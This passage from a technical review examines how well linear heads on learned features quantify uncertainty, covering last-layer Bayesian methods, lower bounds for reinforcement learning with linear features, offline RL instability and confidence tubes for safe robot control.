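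Wilson and colleagues remove this difference by setting the scale separately for each method. For the regression tests, they chose the scale that gave the best calibration on held-out data. In a one-dimensional example, they set the prior variance ten times as high for the last layer as for the full network. Their image scores depend mainly on the ranking of the uncertainties, so the overall scale hardly affects them. Their results show that a last layer with a well-chosen scale can match the full linearisation on average. The variational last layer's good results in the other paper suggest the same.

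For a user with enough held-out data, tuning the prior of a plain last layer is the obvious first step and takes almost no compute. A bandit learner has no such data at the start, and the default prior hurt performance most in that setting. A wider prior derived from the network's gradients may be a better default there than an arbitrary one.

Rescaling can't repair collapse. In the paywall example, the last layer gives both articles the same variance at any scale, while the full linearisation gives the unfamiliar one about ten times as much. Neither paper includes an experiment that shows whether this matters in real networks. Such an experiment would have to tune both methods' scales and then test them on inputs that share features with the training data but have different outcomes. Wilson and colleagues show in two small examples that the last layer's variance grows away from the training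 data, but those networks had two inputs and a single hidden layer of 200 units, which makes collapse unlikely.

Both papers also linearise a single trained network. Training again from different random weights might produce different features and different predictions far from the data, and a linear approximation around one solution doesn't account for this. Wilson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty arises from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves. That is hard to accept, because agreement between two approximations around the same features can't show it.

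Their comparison with deep ensembles suggests the opposite. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts, and the disagreement between them is used to measure uncertainty. In all five tests that compared an ensemble of ResNets with the two linearised models, the ensemble was best at detecting unfamiliar images when the score used mutual information, which measures disagreement between samples. On house numbers, the ensemble scored 0.957, the full linearisation 0.935 and the last-layer model 0.906. But the ensemble took almost 48 hours on CIFAR-10, while the last-layer model took 34 seconds.

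### Benchmark scores and coverage at a chosen input

Neither paper tests whether the interval at a particular input contains the true value with a stated probability. The usual scores average over many inputs, so each can look good even when some intervals are badly wrong.

Average negative log-likelihood can hide large errors on rare inputs. If the stated variance is right for 999 inputs in a thousand, but the error at the remaining one is ten stated standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.05. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report improvements of 0.03 to 0.29 on the five regression data sets, so a method could fail this badly and still score better than the one it is compared with. Calibration error and the average coverage of conformal intervals can hide such failures too, because they also average over inputs.

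AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Dividing every standard deviation by ten leaves that order unchanged but would make the intervals far too narrow. A detector with a high AUROC can also still miss many unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, the last layer's best AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.918. If the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of the familiar images would still accept 37% of the unfamiliar ones.

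The benchmark measures coverage averaged over its test inputs, so a better score would not make the credible interval a confidence set. A decision-maker needs the interval to hold at the input they choose, and their choice can favour inputs with misleadingly small variances. If the editor promotes only articles whose predicted reading time has a variance below 0.2, the article behind a paywall would qualify under the last-layer variance but not under the variance from the full linearisation.

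## Do good features suffice when errors compound over many steps?

Good features are often not enough for a long task, even when some linear head on them gives exactly the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a learner takes H actions, where H is called the horizon. Each action changes the state, and the goal is a high total reward over the episode. A learner with frozen features must chain H linear predictions, so the result depends on how errors carry over from one step to the next.

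### How one-step errors grow

Suppose a transition model predicts the next state with an error of 0.01, and a planner uses each prediction as the input for the next one. If the system multiplies small differences by a factor L per step, the error after H steps can reach

0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

After 20 steps this is 0.09 for L = 0.9, 0.2 for L = 1 and 1.87 for L = 1.2. A one-step accuracy that is ample for a stable system can therefore be useless for an unstable one.

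For random transitions, the relevant error is the probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. If this is 0.01 at every step and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the predicted total over 20 steps is off by at most 0.01 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 1.9. Because the errors only add, the total error grows at most in proportion to H², where H is the number of steps.

Methods that fit values can do much worse. The value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking it and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). A common method works backwards, fitting a head to the rewards of the last step, then a head for each earlier step to that step's reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Errors in the targets carry over into each fit, and extrapolation may enlarge them. If each earlier fit multiplies the error by 1.5, an error of 0.01 at the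 last of 20 steps grows to 22 by the first.

### Linear values and linear transitions

A low-rank transition model assumes that the probability of each next state s′ has the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′),

where μ(s′) is a vector of d numbers. For example, the state and action might determine the probabilities of d hidden situations, each with its own distribution of next states. (The cart model, next state = Wφ + noise, is a different assumption, because there the features determine only the mean of the next state.)

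Under a low-rank model, the expected value of any function v of the next state is φ(s, a)ᵀΣμ(s′)v(s′), which is linear in φ. If the rewards are linear too, every policy has linear values. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* that the converse is false.

A task in which every reward is zero shows why. All values are zero, so a head of zeros reproduces them on any features, whatever the transitions are. But a noisy estimate of the next step's values won't be exactly zero, and the backward method has to fit the expected value of that estimate at the next state. Linearity of the true values doesn't guarantee that the features can express this target.

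### A reward at the end of a tree

A learner that makes a single choice among a few actions can ignore bad features and try every action. Over a long horizon, there are too many sequences of actions to try. In the full construction by Du and colleagues, the states form a binary tree with H levels and two actions per state, and only one state at the bottom gives a reward. With 30 levels, the bottom has about 537 million states.

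As in the bandit version, nearly perpendicular feature vectors keep the best head's predictions within δ of the true values, here at every level. Finding a policy within 1/2 of the best still takes a number of episodes of at least order

min(2^H, exp(dδ²/16)).

This holds even if the learner knows every transition, because only the position of the reward is unknown.

The same bound holds for transition models that are approximately low-rank, if δ limits the error in each probability. That is a weak condition, since errors of 0.01 over a thousand possible next states can add up to a completely wrong distribution. Efficient algorithms exist when the total error over all next states is small.

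The theorem rules out little at ordinary layer sizes. For the exponential term to reach 2^H at H = 20, dδ² (the number of features times the squared error) must be about 222. With 512 features, the error would have to be 0.66. With an error of 0.1, there would have to be more than 22,000 features.

A separate result by Du and colleagues holds even without approximation error. Even if a linear rule on the features picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, finding that rule can take on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) episodes. A learner that can watch an expert needs far fewer episodes.

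Earlier work left open whether it would be enough for the best policy's values to be exactly linear in the features. Later lower bounds show that the number of samples needed can still be exponential (cited in Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021, *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*).

### Exact values, full coverage and an exponential cost

Learning from a fixed data set, known as offline reinforcement learning, is harder still. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's value is exactly linear in the features and that the data cover all d feature directions equally. They prove that estimating a given policy's value can still take on the order of (d/2)^H records for a task of H steps.

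Their construction has d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each of H levels:

- Action 1 leads from any state to the special state of the next level. Action 2 leads to the state with the same number as the current one.
- Each pair of ordinary state and action has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.
- The special state has features 1/√(d/2) in all the directions that belong to action 1. Its value is therefore √(d/2) times the value of action 1 in an ordinary state.
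- The data contain every ordinary pair equally often but never the special state.

Action 1 in an ordinary state gives no reward before the last level, so its value equals that of the next special state. Values therefore grow by a factor of √(d/2) with each level, counting back from the end. The starting state is special, and its value is 1 if the average reward at the last level is (d/2)^(−H/2) and 0 if that average is 0. Each recorded reward at the last level is +1 or −1, so the learner has to detect a tiny average in a lot of noise, and the rest of the data don't help.

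| Features d | Horizon H | Average reward to detect | Records needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.0055 | 33,000 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.00003 | 1.1 billion |
| 512 | 5 | 0.000001 | 1.1 trillion |

In the backward method, with 16 features and 160,000 records per level, or 10,000 for each pair, the predicted value of the special state at the last level has a standard error of about 0.01. One level earlier, this prediction is the target for action 1 in all eight ordinary states, so all eight weights have the same error. These errors add up at that level's special state, which multiplies the error by √8, or about 2.83, and the same happens at each earlier level. The final error is 0.64 with five levels and 116 with ten, for a value that is either 0 or 1.

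The special states also receive rewards, which never appear in the data. These rewards make up exactly the difference between the true values at successive levels, so the true values are linear in the features. The rewards don't make up the difference between the values in any wrong estimate, so the features can't express the target that such an estimate produces.

Wang and colleagues also show when the backward method works. Let C be the largest factor by which any head's mean squared prediction can grow between the recorded states and the states that the policy reaches next. The bound on the squared error contains a factor of C for each level, so over 20 levels these factors multiply to 6.7 if C = 1.1 and to about a million if C = 2. In the construction, C is about d/2.

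A learner that can run the policy avoids the problem by fitting each value to the total reward it observes instead of to an earlier prediction.

### Features from a network trained on the same task

Results from worst-case constructions may not hold for trained features. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk.

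They first trained a policy and a value network on each task with ordinary online reinforcement learning. The final policy became the target, and the last hidden layer of the final value network supplied the frozen features, which should suit the target policy unusually well. They then collected a million records from the target policy and added 0.5, 1 or 2 million records from random play, or a million from one of four weaker policies.

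The learner had to estimate the target policy's value, with a reward t steps ahead counting only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. One method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly fits a head to the reward plus γ times the current prediction for the next state. If φ′ denotes the features of the next state and the target policy's action there, each round multiplies the error in the head by γL, with

L = (Σφφᵀ + nλI)⁻¹Σφφ′ᵀ,

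where n is the number of records and λ the ridge penalty.

If a single feature equals 1 in the data and 1.1 at the next state, then with a tiny penalty and γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the error by 1.089. After 100 rounds the error is about 5,000 times as large. L doesn't depend on the rewards, so a user with frozen features can compute it in advance and check whether γL has an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1.

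The guarantee for this method requires C to be below 1/γ², which is only 1.02 for γ = 0.99.

The other method, least-squares temporal difference learning, solves directly for the head that another round of fitting would leave unchanged, so its error can't grow from round to round. The table shows its root-mean-square error on four tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Average true value | Target policy's data only | With 0.5 million random records | With 1 million | With 2 million |
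|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44 | 48 | 58 | 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 37 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The error rose on every task, even though the learner kept all the good data and received additional data. It ended at only 5% of the true value on Hopper but reached 20% on Walker2d.

Fitted Q-iteration did far worse with data from the weaker policies. In 9 of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, its error exceeded 1,000. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the average difference in value between the two policies, so the estimate was too inaccurate to compare them. On HalfCheetah, however, the error was well below the difference in all four cases. These results use whichever of five ridge penalties gave the lowest true error, which a real user can't compute.

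Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well the features fit the values in states that only random play reaches, so misspecification may explain part of the errors. It can't explain them fully, because some grew exponentially from round to round. Errors also grew exponentially in a simulation with exactly linear values and no noise.

The data in these experiments were still useful. As the team points out, weighting the records by how likely the target policy was to produce them would have worked, because at least 30% of the data came from that policy. Real data sets rarely contain that much data from the target policy.

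### Low inherent Bellman error

The backward method becomes reliable if the features can express the target for every head, including wrong ones. For a learner looking for the best policy, the target is

r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of θᵀφ(s′, a′)].

For each θ, the best head on the current step's features approximates this target with some error at the worst state and action. The inherent Bellman error, I, is the largest such error over all θ. It is zero for a low-rank model with linear rewards. It can be large in the task where every reward is zero, even though all values are exactly linear.

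For K episodes with d features at each step, Zanette and colleagues prove regret of order

Hd√K + H√d·I·K,

up to logarithms, and show that no method can do much better. With 16 features, ten steps and I = 0.01, the second term is 0.4 per episode, on a scale where values lie between −1 and 1. The corresponding figure for a bandit is 0.04, so the loss grows in proportion to the horizon and not exponentially.

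Their algorithm, ELEANOR, chooses the heads for all H steps together, each from its own ellipsoid, to maximize the predicted value of the starting state. It can't add an exploration bonus at each step instead, because the bonus is not linear in the features and a low I guarantees nothing about nonlinear targets. Zanette and colleagues leave open whether a computer can solve this maximization problem efficiently. The user also has to know I to construct the ellipsoids.

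Widening the layer adds features, which can increase I but never increases ε. With a constant reward and one constant feature, every target is constant and I is zero. A second feature adds new value functions, whose targets may not be linear in the two features.

### Learning the features while exploring

Rep-UCB, the algorithm of Uehara and colleagues, assumes a low-rank transition model but doesn't know its features. It works as follows in each episode:

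1. It runs the current policy, stops after a random number of steps, and records the results of two random actions in a row.
2. It fits φ and μ together to all recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class of M candidate models.
3. It recomputes the matrix V from stored records with the new features.
4. It gives every state and action a bonus proportional to ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}, up to a cap.
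5. It finds the best policy in the learned model for the reward plus the bonus, and uses that policy in the next episode.

Recomputing V removes representation drift, but the features still depend on old data. Uehara and colleagues therefore prove only that, with the bonus, every policy's predicted value from the start is at most slightly below its true value. They stress that the bonus doesn't bound the model's error at each state and action, as a confidence width would. Their proof measures progress with the true features, which the algorithm has no access to.

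If the total discounted reward is at most 1, the number of samples needed to come within ε₁ of the best policy is of order

d⁴A² log(M/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ε₁²),

up to further logarithms, where A is the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of failure. The table evaluates each factor for an effective horizon of ten steps.

| Factor | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d⁴ | 16 features | 65,536 |
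| A² | 5 actions | 25 |
| 1/(1 − γ)⁵ | γ = 0.9 | 100,000 |
| log(M/δ) | a million models, δ = 0.05 | 17 |
| 1/ε₁² | ε₁ = 0.1 | 100 |

The product is about 3 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constants, so the bound is too large to guide the choice of sample size in practice. The bound matters because none of its factors grows exponentially with the horizon or depends on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for the same problem, FLAMBE, has a bound with factors of A⁹ and 1/ε₁¹⁰. For the network with 100,000 weights from the bandit example, the logarithm rises from 17 to about 693,000.

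Fitting the model by maximum likelihood may be intractable. The analysis assumes that the model class contains the true model and that a routine always finds the best model in the class. Training a network by gradient descent doesn't guarantee finding the best model. Planning is easier because the learned model is linear in known features, so a standard method can solve it in polynomial time.

An offline version subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. Its error depends on how well the data cover the true features, and with the even coverage that Wang, Foster and Kakade assumed, the coverage factor is at most d. If the data-collecting policy also gives every action a reasonable chance, the number of records needed grows only as a power of d. The stronger assumption about transitions removes the exponential growth.

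### Adding a constraint

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends feature learning to tasks with a constraint. Each step yields a reward and a utility, and the expected total utility must reach a threshold. The algorithm raises the weight on utility when the estimated total is below the threshold and lowers it when the estimate is above. It learns features that predict a class of functions of the next state, without estimating the transition probabilities.

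Over K rounds, the regret and the total constraint violation are both of order

d²H³A^(3/2)K^(3/4)/κ,

up to logarithms, where κ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. With known features, an earlier bound is of order d^(3/2)H²√K/κ. For 16 features, ten steps, five actions and κ = 1, the earlier bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 410,000 rounds. The new one needs about 7 × 10²¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their rate is the best possible.

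The guarantee requires the true features to be in the candidate class. Its measure of violation is also lenient, because a surplus in one round can cancel a shortfall in another. For example, a learner that misses the threshold by 1 in half of the rounds and exceeds it by 1 in the rest has a total violation of zero.

The bounds also leave out the extra runs that collect data for learning the features. Each run ends with a random action. With ten steps per episode, the learner takes 120 steps per round, and only 10 of them count toward the regret and the violation. The experiments replace the feature-learning step with a simpler one that the theorem doesn't cover.

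## Can a linear head on learned features support safety constraints in control?

A linear head on learned features can support safety constraints if the features are nearly exact and the planner accounts for every head in the confidence set. In a common pipeline, a network learns features from many related systems, and a Bayesian regression then fits the head on the new system. A confidence ellipsoid bounds the head, and simulations turn this ellipsoid into a tube, the set of states the system might reach at each future step. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube is safe.

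### Learning features for a family of systems

The first two steps often use ALPaCA, a method that Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, developed for robots. It needs records from many systems of the same kind, such as pendulums with different masses and lengths. Snoek and colleagues added a Bayesian head after training the network, but ALPaCA trains the features and the head's prior together:

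1. It picks one system at random and takes that system's first t records, where t is also random.
2. It fits the head to these records by Bayesian regression, starting from a prior with mean θ̄₀ and precision matrix Λ₀.
3. It scores the resulting predictions on the system's remaining records by their log-likelihood, which penalises variances that are too small or too large.
4. It improves the network's weights, θ̄₀ and Λ₀ by gradient descent through the regression formula.

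On a new system, the features stay frozen and only the head changes. Because the features were learned from other systems' data, they meet the timing condition of the ellipsoid proof without a data split.

In one test on sine curves of unknown amplitude and phase, ALPaCA estimated nearly the whole curve well after one data point, and its variance was close to zero within five. The variance also shrank quickly in a version that skipped the second step in training, but that version's predictions were wrong. A shrinking variance is therefore not evidence that the features suit the task.

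Harrison and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with a known variance. They leave open how many training systems the method needs and how to keep it from overfitting to them.

### From an ellipsoid to a safe plan

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, use ALPaCA for robots that have to move safely before they know their own dynamics, for example after picking up a payload of unknown mass. The next state is a known function of the current state and the control input, plus an unknown function, plus bounded noise. The method rests on three assumptions:

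- **A safe start.** The robot begins in a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely, whatever the payload and the noise.
- **Exact features.** For every possible payload, some head on the learned features reproduces the unknown function exactly.
- **A calibrated prior.** If the payload is a random draw from the training distribution, the true head lies in a stated prior ellipsoid with high probability.

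For each of the m state coordinates, the confidence set contains every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Λ ≤ β, where Λ is Λ₀ plus the sum of φφᵀ over the new records and

β = σ[√(2 log(√(det Λ/det Λ₀)/δ′)) + √(r·q)].

Here δ′ = δ/(2m), q is the (1 − δ′) quantile of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, and r is the largest eigenvalue of Λ₀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. This is the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with a learned prior in place of the norm bound S.

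Replacing S helps because S was the hardest input to justify, but it changes what the probability means. With δ = 0.1, the permitted 10% failure probability is split equally between unlucky noise and systems whose true head lies outside the prior ellipsoid. The guarantee is an average over payloads, so the failure probability for an unusual payload can be much higher than 10%.

The factor r also makes the set larger than necessary. With 32 features, six coordinates and δ = 0.1, the radius before any new data is 10.5σ if r = 1. If the largest eigenvalue of Λ₀ is 100 times the smallest, r is 100 and the radius is 77σ. But Λ is at least as large as Λ₀ in every direction, so the prior's contribution never exceeds σ√q. The user can therefore cap r at 1 without losing the guarantee. Lew and colleagues instead add a training penalty that lowers r, and they report that the robot then reaches its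 goal sooner. The cap might provide part of that benefit without changing the training.

To build the tube, the planner takes a candidate sequence of control inputs and considers the path it would produce under every θ in the ellipsoids and every permitted noise sequence. The robot then works as follows:

1. It looks for a plan whose whole tube avoids the obstacles, respects the speed limits and ends in the goal region.
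2. If it finds none, it looks for an exploratory plan whose tube is safe and ends back in the starting region. Among these, it prefers plans with a large value of ½ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), summed over steps and coordinates, because they pass through states where the head is uncertain.
3. It carries out the plan. After exploring, it updates the head and starts again.

Under the three assumptions, the probability that the robot satisfies every constraint at every step is at least 1 − δ, however long the task takes. This holds because if the true heads lie in their ellipsoids at all times, the real path lies in the tube, which the planner has already checked. A separate 99% guarantee for each step would be much weaker, because over 100 steps the failure probabilities could add up to 1. If the goal is unreachable, the robot keeps exploring safely near its starting point.

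### How the planner computes the tube

The theorem assumes exact tubes, which are too hard to compute for neural features, so Lew and colleagues approximate them. They draw up to 2,500 combinations of heads and noise, simulate each one, and take the convex hull of the resulting states. They acknowledge that this approximation has no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

The shortfall can be large, because random samples rarely come close to the worst head when there are many features. For a one-step prediction without noise, if the samples are spread evenly over the surface of an ellipsoid with 32 features, the most extreme of 2,500 samples typically reaches only about 57% of the true half-width. Reaching 90% would take more than a trillion samples.

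The obstacle constraint makes up for at least some of this shortfall. The planner puts a box around the sampled states and an ellipsoid around the box, which widens the margin along each axis by a factor of √6 if the shapes cover all six coordinates, or √2 if they cover only the two positions. In this example, a factor of √6 more than makes up for the shortfall, while √2 brings the margin to about 80% of what it should be.

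### Results in simulation and on hardware

In the main simulation, a free-flying robot carries an unknown payload through a field of obstacles. The combined mass is between 25 and 60 kg, and the payload can shift the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. Each row of the table covers 250 random problems at each noise level. A run succeeds if the robot satisfies all constraints and reaches the goal.

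| Method | Avoids obstacles, low noise | Succeeds, low noise | Avoids obstacles, high noise | Succeeds, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, δ = 0.1 | 97.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Learned features, δ = 0.2 | 95.6% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| Learned features, δ = 0.5 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 87.6% | 82.8% |
| Learned features, best estimate only | 39.6% | 19.6% | 58.8% | 37.2% |
| 128 random features, δ = 0.1 | 84.0% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 54.4% |

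The fourth row shows how much the confidence set contributes. Without it, the robot went straight for the goal and usually failed.

Lew and colleagues' claim that the results verify their theorem is too strong. At high noise with δ = 0.1, the success rate was 90.0% ± 3.7%, so the true rate could be below the promised 90%. At low noise, the rate hardly changed with δ, and the team suspects that most of the failures came from sampled tubes that were too small. The experiments test the whole system, including its approximations, so they can't show whether the ellipsoids alone had the stated coverage.

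The last row is the most useful evidence about bad features. With random features, the robot hit an obstacle in 16% of runs and explored only once before heading for the goal, compared with two or three times with the learned features. The team calibrated the prior for the random features too, and attributes the failures to features that couldn't express the dynamics. The planner seems to have been overconfident when the bad features should have made it cautious.

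A second simulation used a robot arm with three links, each weighing between 1.75 and 2.25 kg in training. The method handled both a light and a heavy arm safely after two exploratory movements. The light arm had links of 1.85 kg, and the team notes that a lighter one would have left the starting region within a second. The first assumption therefore seems to fail for part of the training range.

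In the hardware tests, a 16 kg robot floated on air bearings over a granite table with a slight, unknown tilt. In the run the team describes in detail, it first drifted with almost no thrust to measure the tilt, then made two stronger movements to learn its inertia, and then reached the goal without breaking a constraint. A planner that used only the best estimate hit obstacles. In some other runs, the robot stayed near its starting region and did not reach the goal, because noisy measurements and differences from the simulator had made the head inaccurate, the optimiser found no plan, or the gas tanks were too empty. The team doesn't report how many hardware runs succeeded, so these tests don't measure coverage.

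### Cancelling what the head has learned

The tube has to allow for the unknown function at every step. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, shrink the problem by using the control input to counteract the learned part. Their systems have the form

next state = Ax + Bu + Wφ(x) + noise,

where x is the state, u is the control input, A and B are known, and φ(x) has length at most 1. The controller estimates Wφ(x) and subtracts as much of it as the inputs can reach. A robust planner treats the rest as a bounded disturbance, which consists of noise, estimation error and any part of Wφ(x) that no input can counteract.

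Suppose there is one state coordinate, and the input acts on it directly and can range from −2 to 2. The estimated row of W has length 0.5 and is off by at most 0.1. The controller reserves 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 for the cancellation, counting the error twice because a later estimate may lie on the opposite side of the true value. This leaves the planner ±1.3 to withstand a disturbance of 0.1 plus the noise. Without the cancellation, it would have the full ±2 but face a disturbance of 0.7 plus the noise.

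Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a safe plan at the start, it will find one at every later step, and the constraints will hold throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires that the confidence set for W never grow. Regression ellipsoids don't always satisfy this, because their radius increases with the amount of data and the data may not cover some directions. The controller therefore keeps its old estimate until new data shrink the set.

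The confidence radius comes from Lew and colleagues, but the printed version has two errors. It uses the number of states instead of the number of features, which makes the confidence set too small when there are more features than states. It also assigns the full failure probability δ to both the noise and the prior, so the guarantee it supports holds with probability 1 − 2δ, not 1 − δ. Using their original formula fixes both errors.

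In the simulations, the controller tolerated unknown terms about twice as large as a comparable planner without cancellation could. The most demanding test was a simplified drone in winds of 3 to 5 metres per second, with five features learned by ALPaCA. The comparison planner could not guarantee safety in any of these tasks, while the new controller performed well from its first flight. The team reports costs and the range of conditions in which a plan exists, but not how often the controller broke a constraint over many runs, so the stated probability remains untested.

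### Why the number of features matters so much here

Sinha and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals scale poorly with the number of features, so they prefer a few learned features to many random ones. Their controller is also especially cautious with these intervals. Because the bound must hold for every state the controller might visit, it replaces the confidence width at the current input with the largest width any feature vector of length 1 could have.

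This removes the benefit of a low effective dimension. In the earlier example with 512 features and rapidly shrinking eigenvalues, the typical half-width was 0.06, but it was 1.8 along a direction with almost no data. This controller would have to plan for 1.8, even if the system never moved in that direction. A designer using it should remove directions the data don't cover, provided the dynamics don't depend on them.

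### What a feature error does to the tube

Sinha and colleagues say they don't consider misspecified features. For future work, they suggest tightening the constraints by an estimate of the feature error, for example from a bootstrap. However, a bootstrap misses any error that all the resamples share.

In one of their toy examples, they estimated two weights from measurements with noise between −0.4 and 0.4, using a method that discards every pair of weights that contradicts a measurement. With correct features, this worked better than regression. But adding a constant of only 0.05 to every measurement made the method discard the true weights, and after 13 measurements no pairs were left. The regression estimates hardly changed.

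Sinha and colleagues conclude that regression is the more practical choice. But the empty set was a useful sign that the assumed error bound was too small, and regression gives no such sign. If the designer knows that the bias is at most 0.05, widening the error bound from ±0.4 to ±0.45 makes the first method valid again.

For the ellipsoid, a feature error of up to ε widens the tube in two ways. It shifts the fitted head, which can increase the radius by as much as ε√n after n observations, as in the bandit case. The real next state can also differ from the best head's prediction by up to ε at every step. Lew and colleagues prove a version of the first effect in an appendix but leave its consequences for the tube to future work.

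Suppose a robot has to pass through a gap 10 cm wide at the end of a 20-step plan. At each step its sideways position changes by a planned amount, an unknown amount θ*ᵀφ and noise of at most 0.1 cm. The head has 16 features and 10,000 evenly spread observations, as in the running example, with all lengths in centimetres. The sideways uncertainty then grows at each step by at most

0.082 + 0.1 + 4ε + ε.

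The terms are the confidence half-width, the noise, the shift in the fitted head and the direct feature error. After 20 steps the tube's half-width is (3.63 + 100ε) cm. The tightened constraint requires the planned path to cross the gap within 5 − (3.63 + 100ε) cm of its centre. This allowed distance is 1.37 cm at ε = 0 and 0.37 cm at ε = 0.01. Above ε = 0.014, no plan satisfies the constraint.

Two changes make the tube narrower. The calculation above lets the worst θ change from step to step, but the real θ* is fixed. Lew and colleagues keep one θ for each simulated path, so errors at different steps can partly cancel. If the feature vectors along the path point in unrelated directions, the head's contribution scales with √20 instead of 20. Feedback narrows the tube even more. In the last column of the table, a controller measures the position at every step and halves any deviation from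 the plan.

| Feature error ε (cm) | Worst θ at each step | One θ per path | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 cm | 2.4 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 0.01 | 4.6 cm | 2.7 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 0.02 | 5.6 cm | 3.1 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 0.1 | 13.6 cm | 6.2 cm | 1.4 cm |
| **No safe plan above** | **ε = 0.014** | **ε = 0.07** | **ε = 0.46** |

Feedback leaves the planner less control input to work with, because it has to reserve some for corrections. Lew and colleagues left feedback out of their simulations to make the test of the confidence sets harder, then added it on the hardware.

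More data help only a little, because the terms with ε don't shrink. With a million observations, the limit in the first column rises from 0.014 to 0.028. With 512 features and 10,000 observations, the half-width is 24 cm in the first column and about 7 cm in the second even if the features are perfect, so the robot can't plan a way through without feedback. The tube is wider for an unstable system. If each step multiplied earlier deviations by 1.2, the tube for 16 features would extend 34 cm to either side at ε = 0.

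The planner can use these formulas only if someone supplies ε. If it assumes ε = 0 when the true value is 0.02, it may accept a path 1.37 cm from the centre of the gap, although the robot's real position can differ from the plan by up to 5.63 cm. In the worst case the robot ends up 2 cm inside the obstacle, and nothing in the plan indicates the danger. Lew and colleagues suggest using predictive performance on validation data to check whether the features are exact. That measures the average error on the states in the data set, but the tube requires a bound on the worst error over every state the robot might visit.

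### Bounding the prediction error directly

Another approach uses conformal prediction to bound the prediction error directly, without relying on the head. Online conformal prediction adjusts the interval as the system runs, so unlike split conformal prediction, it doesn't need exchangeable records.

In a simple version, the controller predicts the next state to within ±w. If the real state falls outside that range, a miss, the controller increases w by 0.19. Otherwise it decreases w by 0.01. One miss raises w as much as 19 hits lower it, so the miss rate has to settle near 5%. If no prediction is off by more than 1 and w starts at 0, w can't rise above 1.19. The number of misses in T steps is then at most 0.05T + 6, or 56 in 1,000 steps.

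This holds for any features and any model, including a network that keeps training, because the argument depends only on the record of hits and misses. It doesn't require realizability, a prior or a value for ε.

The guarantees also differ, because Lew and colleagues bound the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole task, while the online method allows about 50 misses in every 1,000 steps, and these can occur when a miss is most dangerous. For example, a robot might meet an obstacle every 100 steps and predict badly only there. It would miss five times in a row until w was large enough, then predict correctly for 95 steps while w shrank again. The miss rate would be exactly 5%, with every miss next to an obstacle.

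A miss doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because the plan may have had some safety margin. But when w grows after a miss, the current plan may no longer count as safe, and there may be no other safe plan. Sinha and colleagues exclude this case in their proof by requiring sets that never grow.

Long plans delay feedback, because the controller can check a 20-step prediction only after 20 steps. One solution is to keep 20 separate values of w and use them in rotation, so that each result arrives just before the controller needs that value again. Each value is then updated on only one prediction in 20. The bound on misses in 1,000 steps rises from 56 to about 170, or 17% of steps, and lowering the bound to 6% takes around 10,000 steps.

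### World models on frozen visual encoders

Many robots have only a camera image and no measured state. A world model on a frozen visual encoder predicts how each action will change the image's features. For example, *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a transformer to predict the next-step features of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. The planner then searches for actions predicted to produce features close to those of a goal image.

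The transformer is a nonlinear model on frozen features, so the ellipsoid doesn't apply to it. It returns a single prediction, without a confidence set or an interval of known coverage.

Replacing the transformer with a linear head would make an ellipsoid possible, but it might be of little use. An encoder that produces 384 numbers for each of an image's 196 patches has 75,264 output coordinates. Even if the head predicted each coordinate to within 0.05, the whole vector could be off by 0.05 × √75,264, or about 14.

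A rule such as "stay 10 cm away from the wall" is also hard to check because it refers to distances in the room, not to features. Checking it requires a second learned map from features to distances, with its own unknown error. If feature collapse has given a safe scene and a dangerous one the same features, any such map will give them the same distance. Online conformal prediction could control how often the predicted features are wrong, but converting a bound on features into centimetres would still require the second map.
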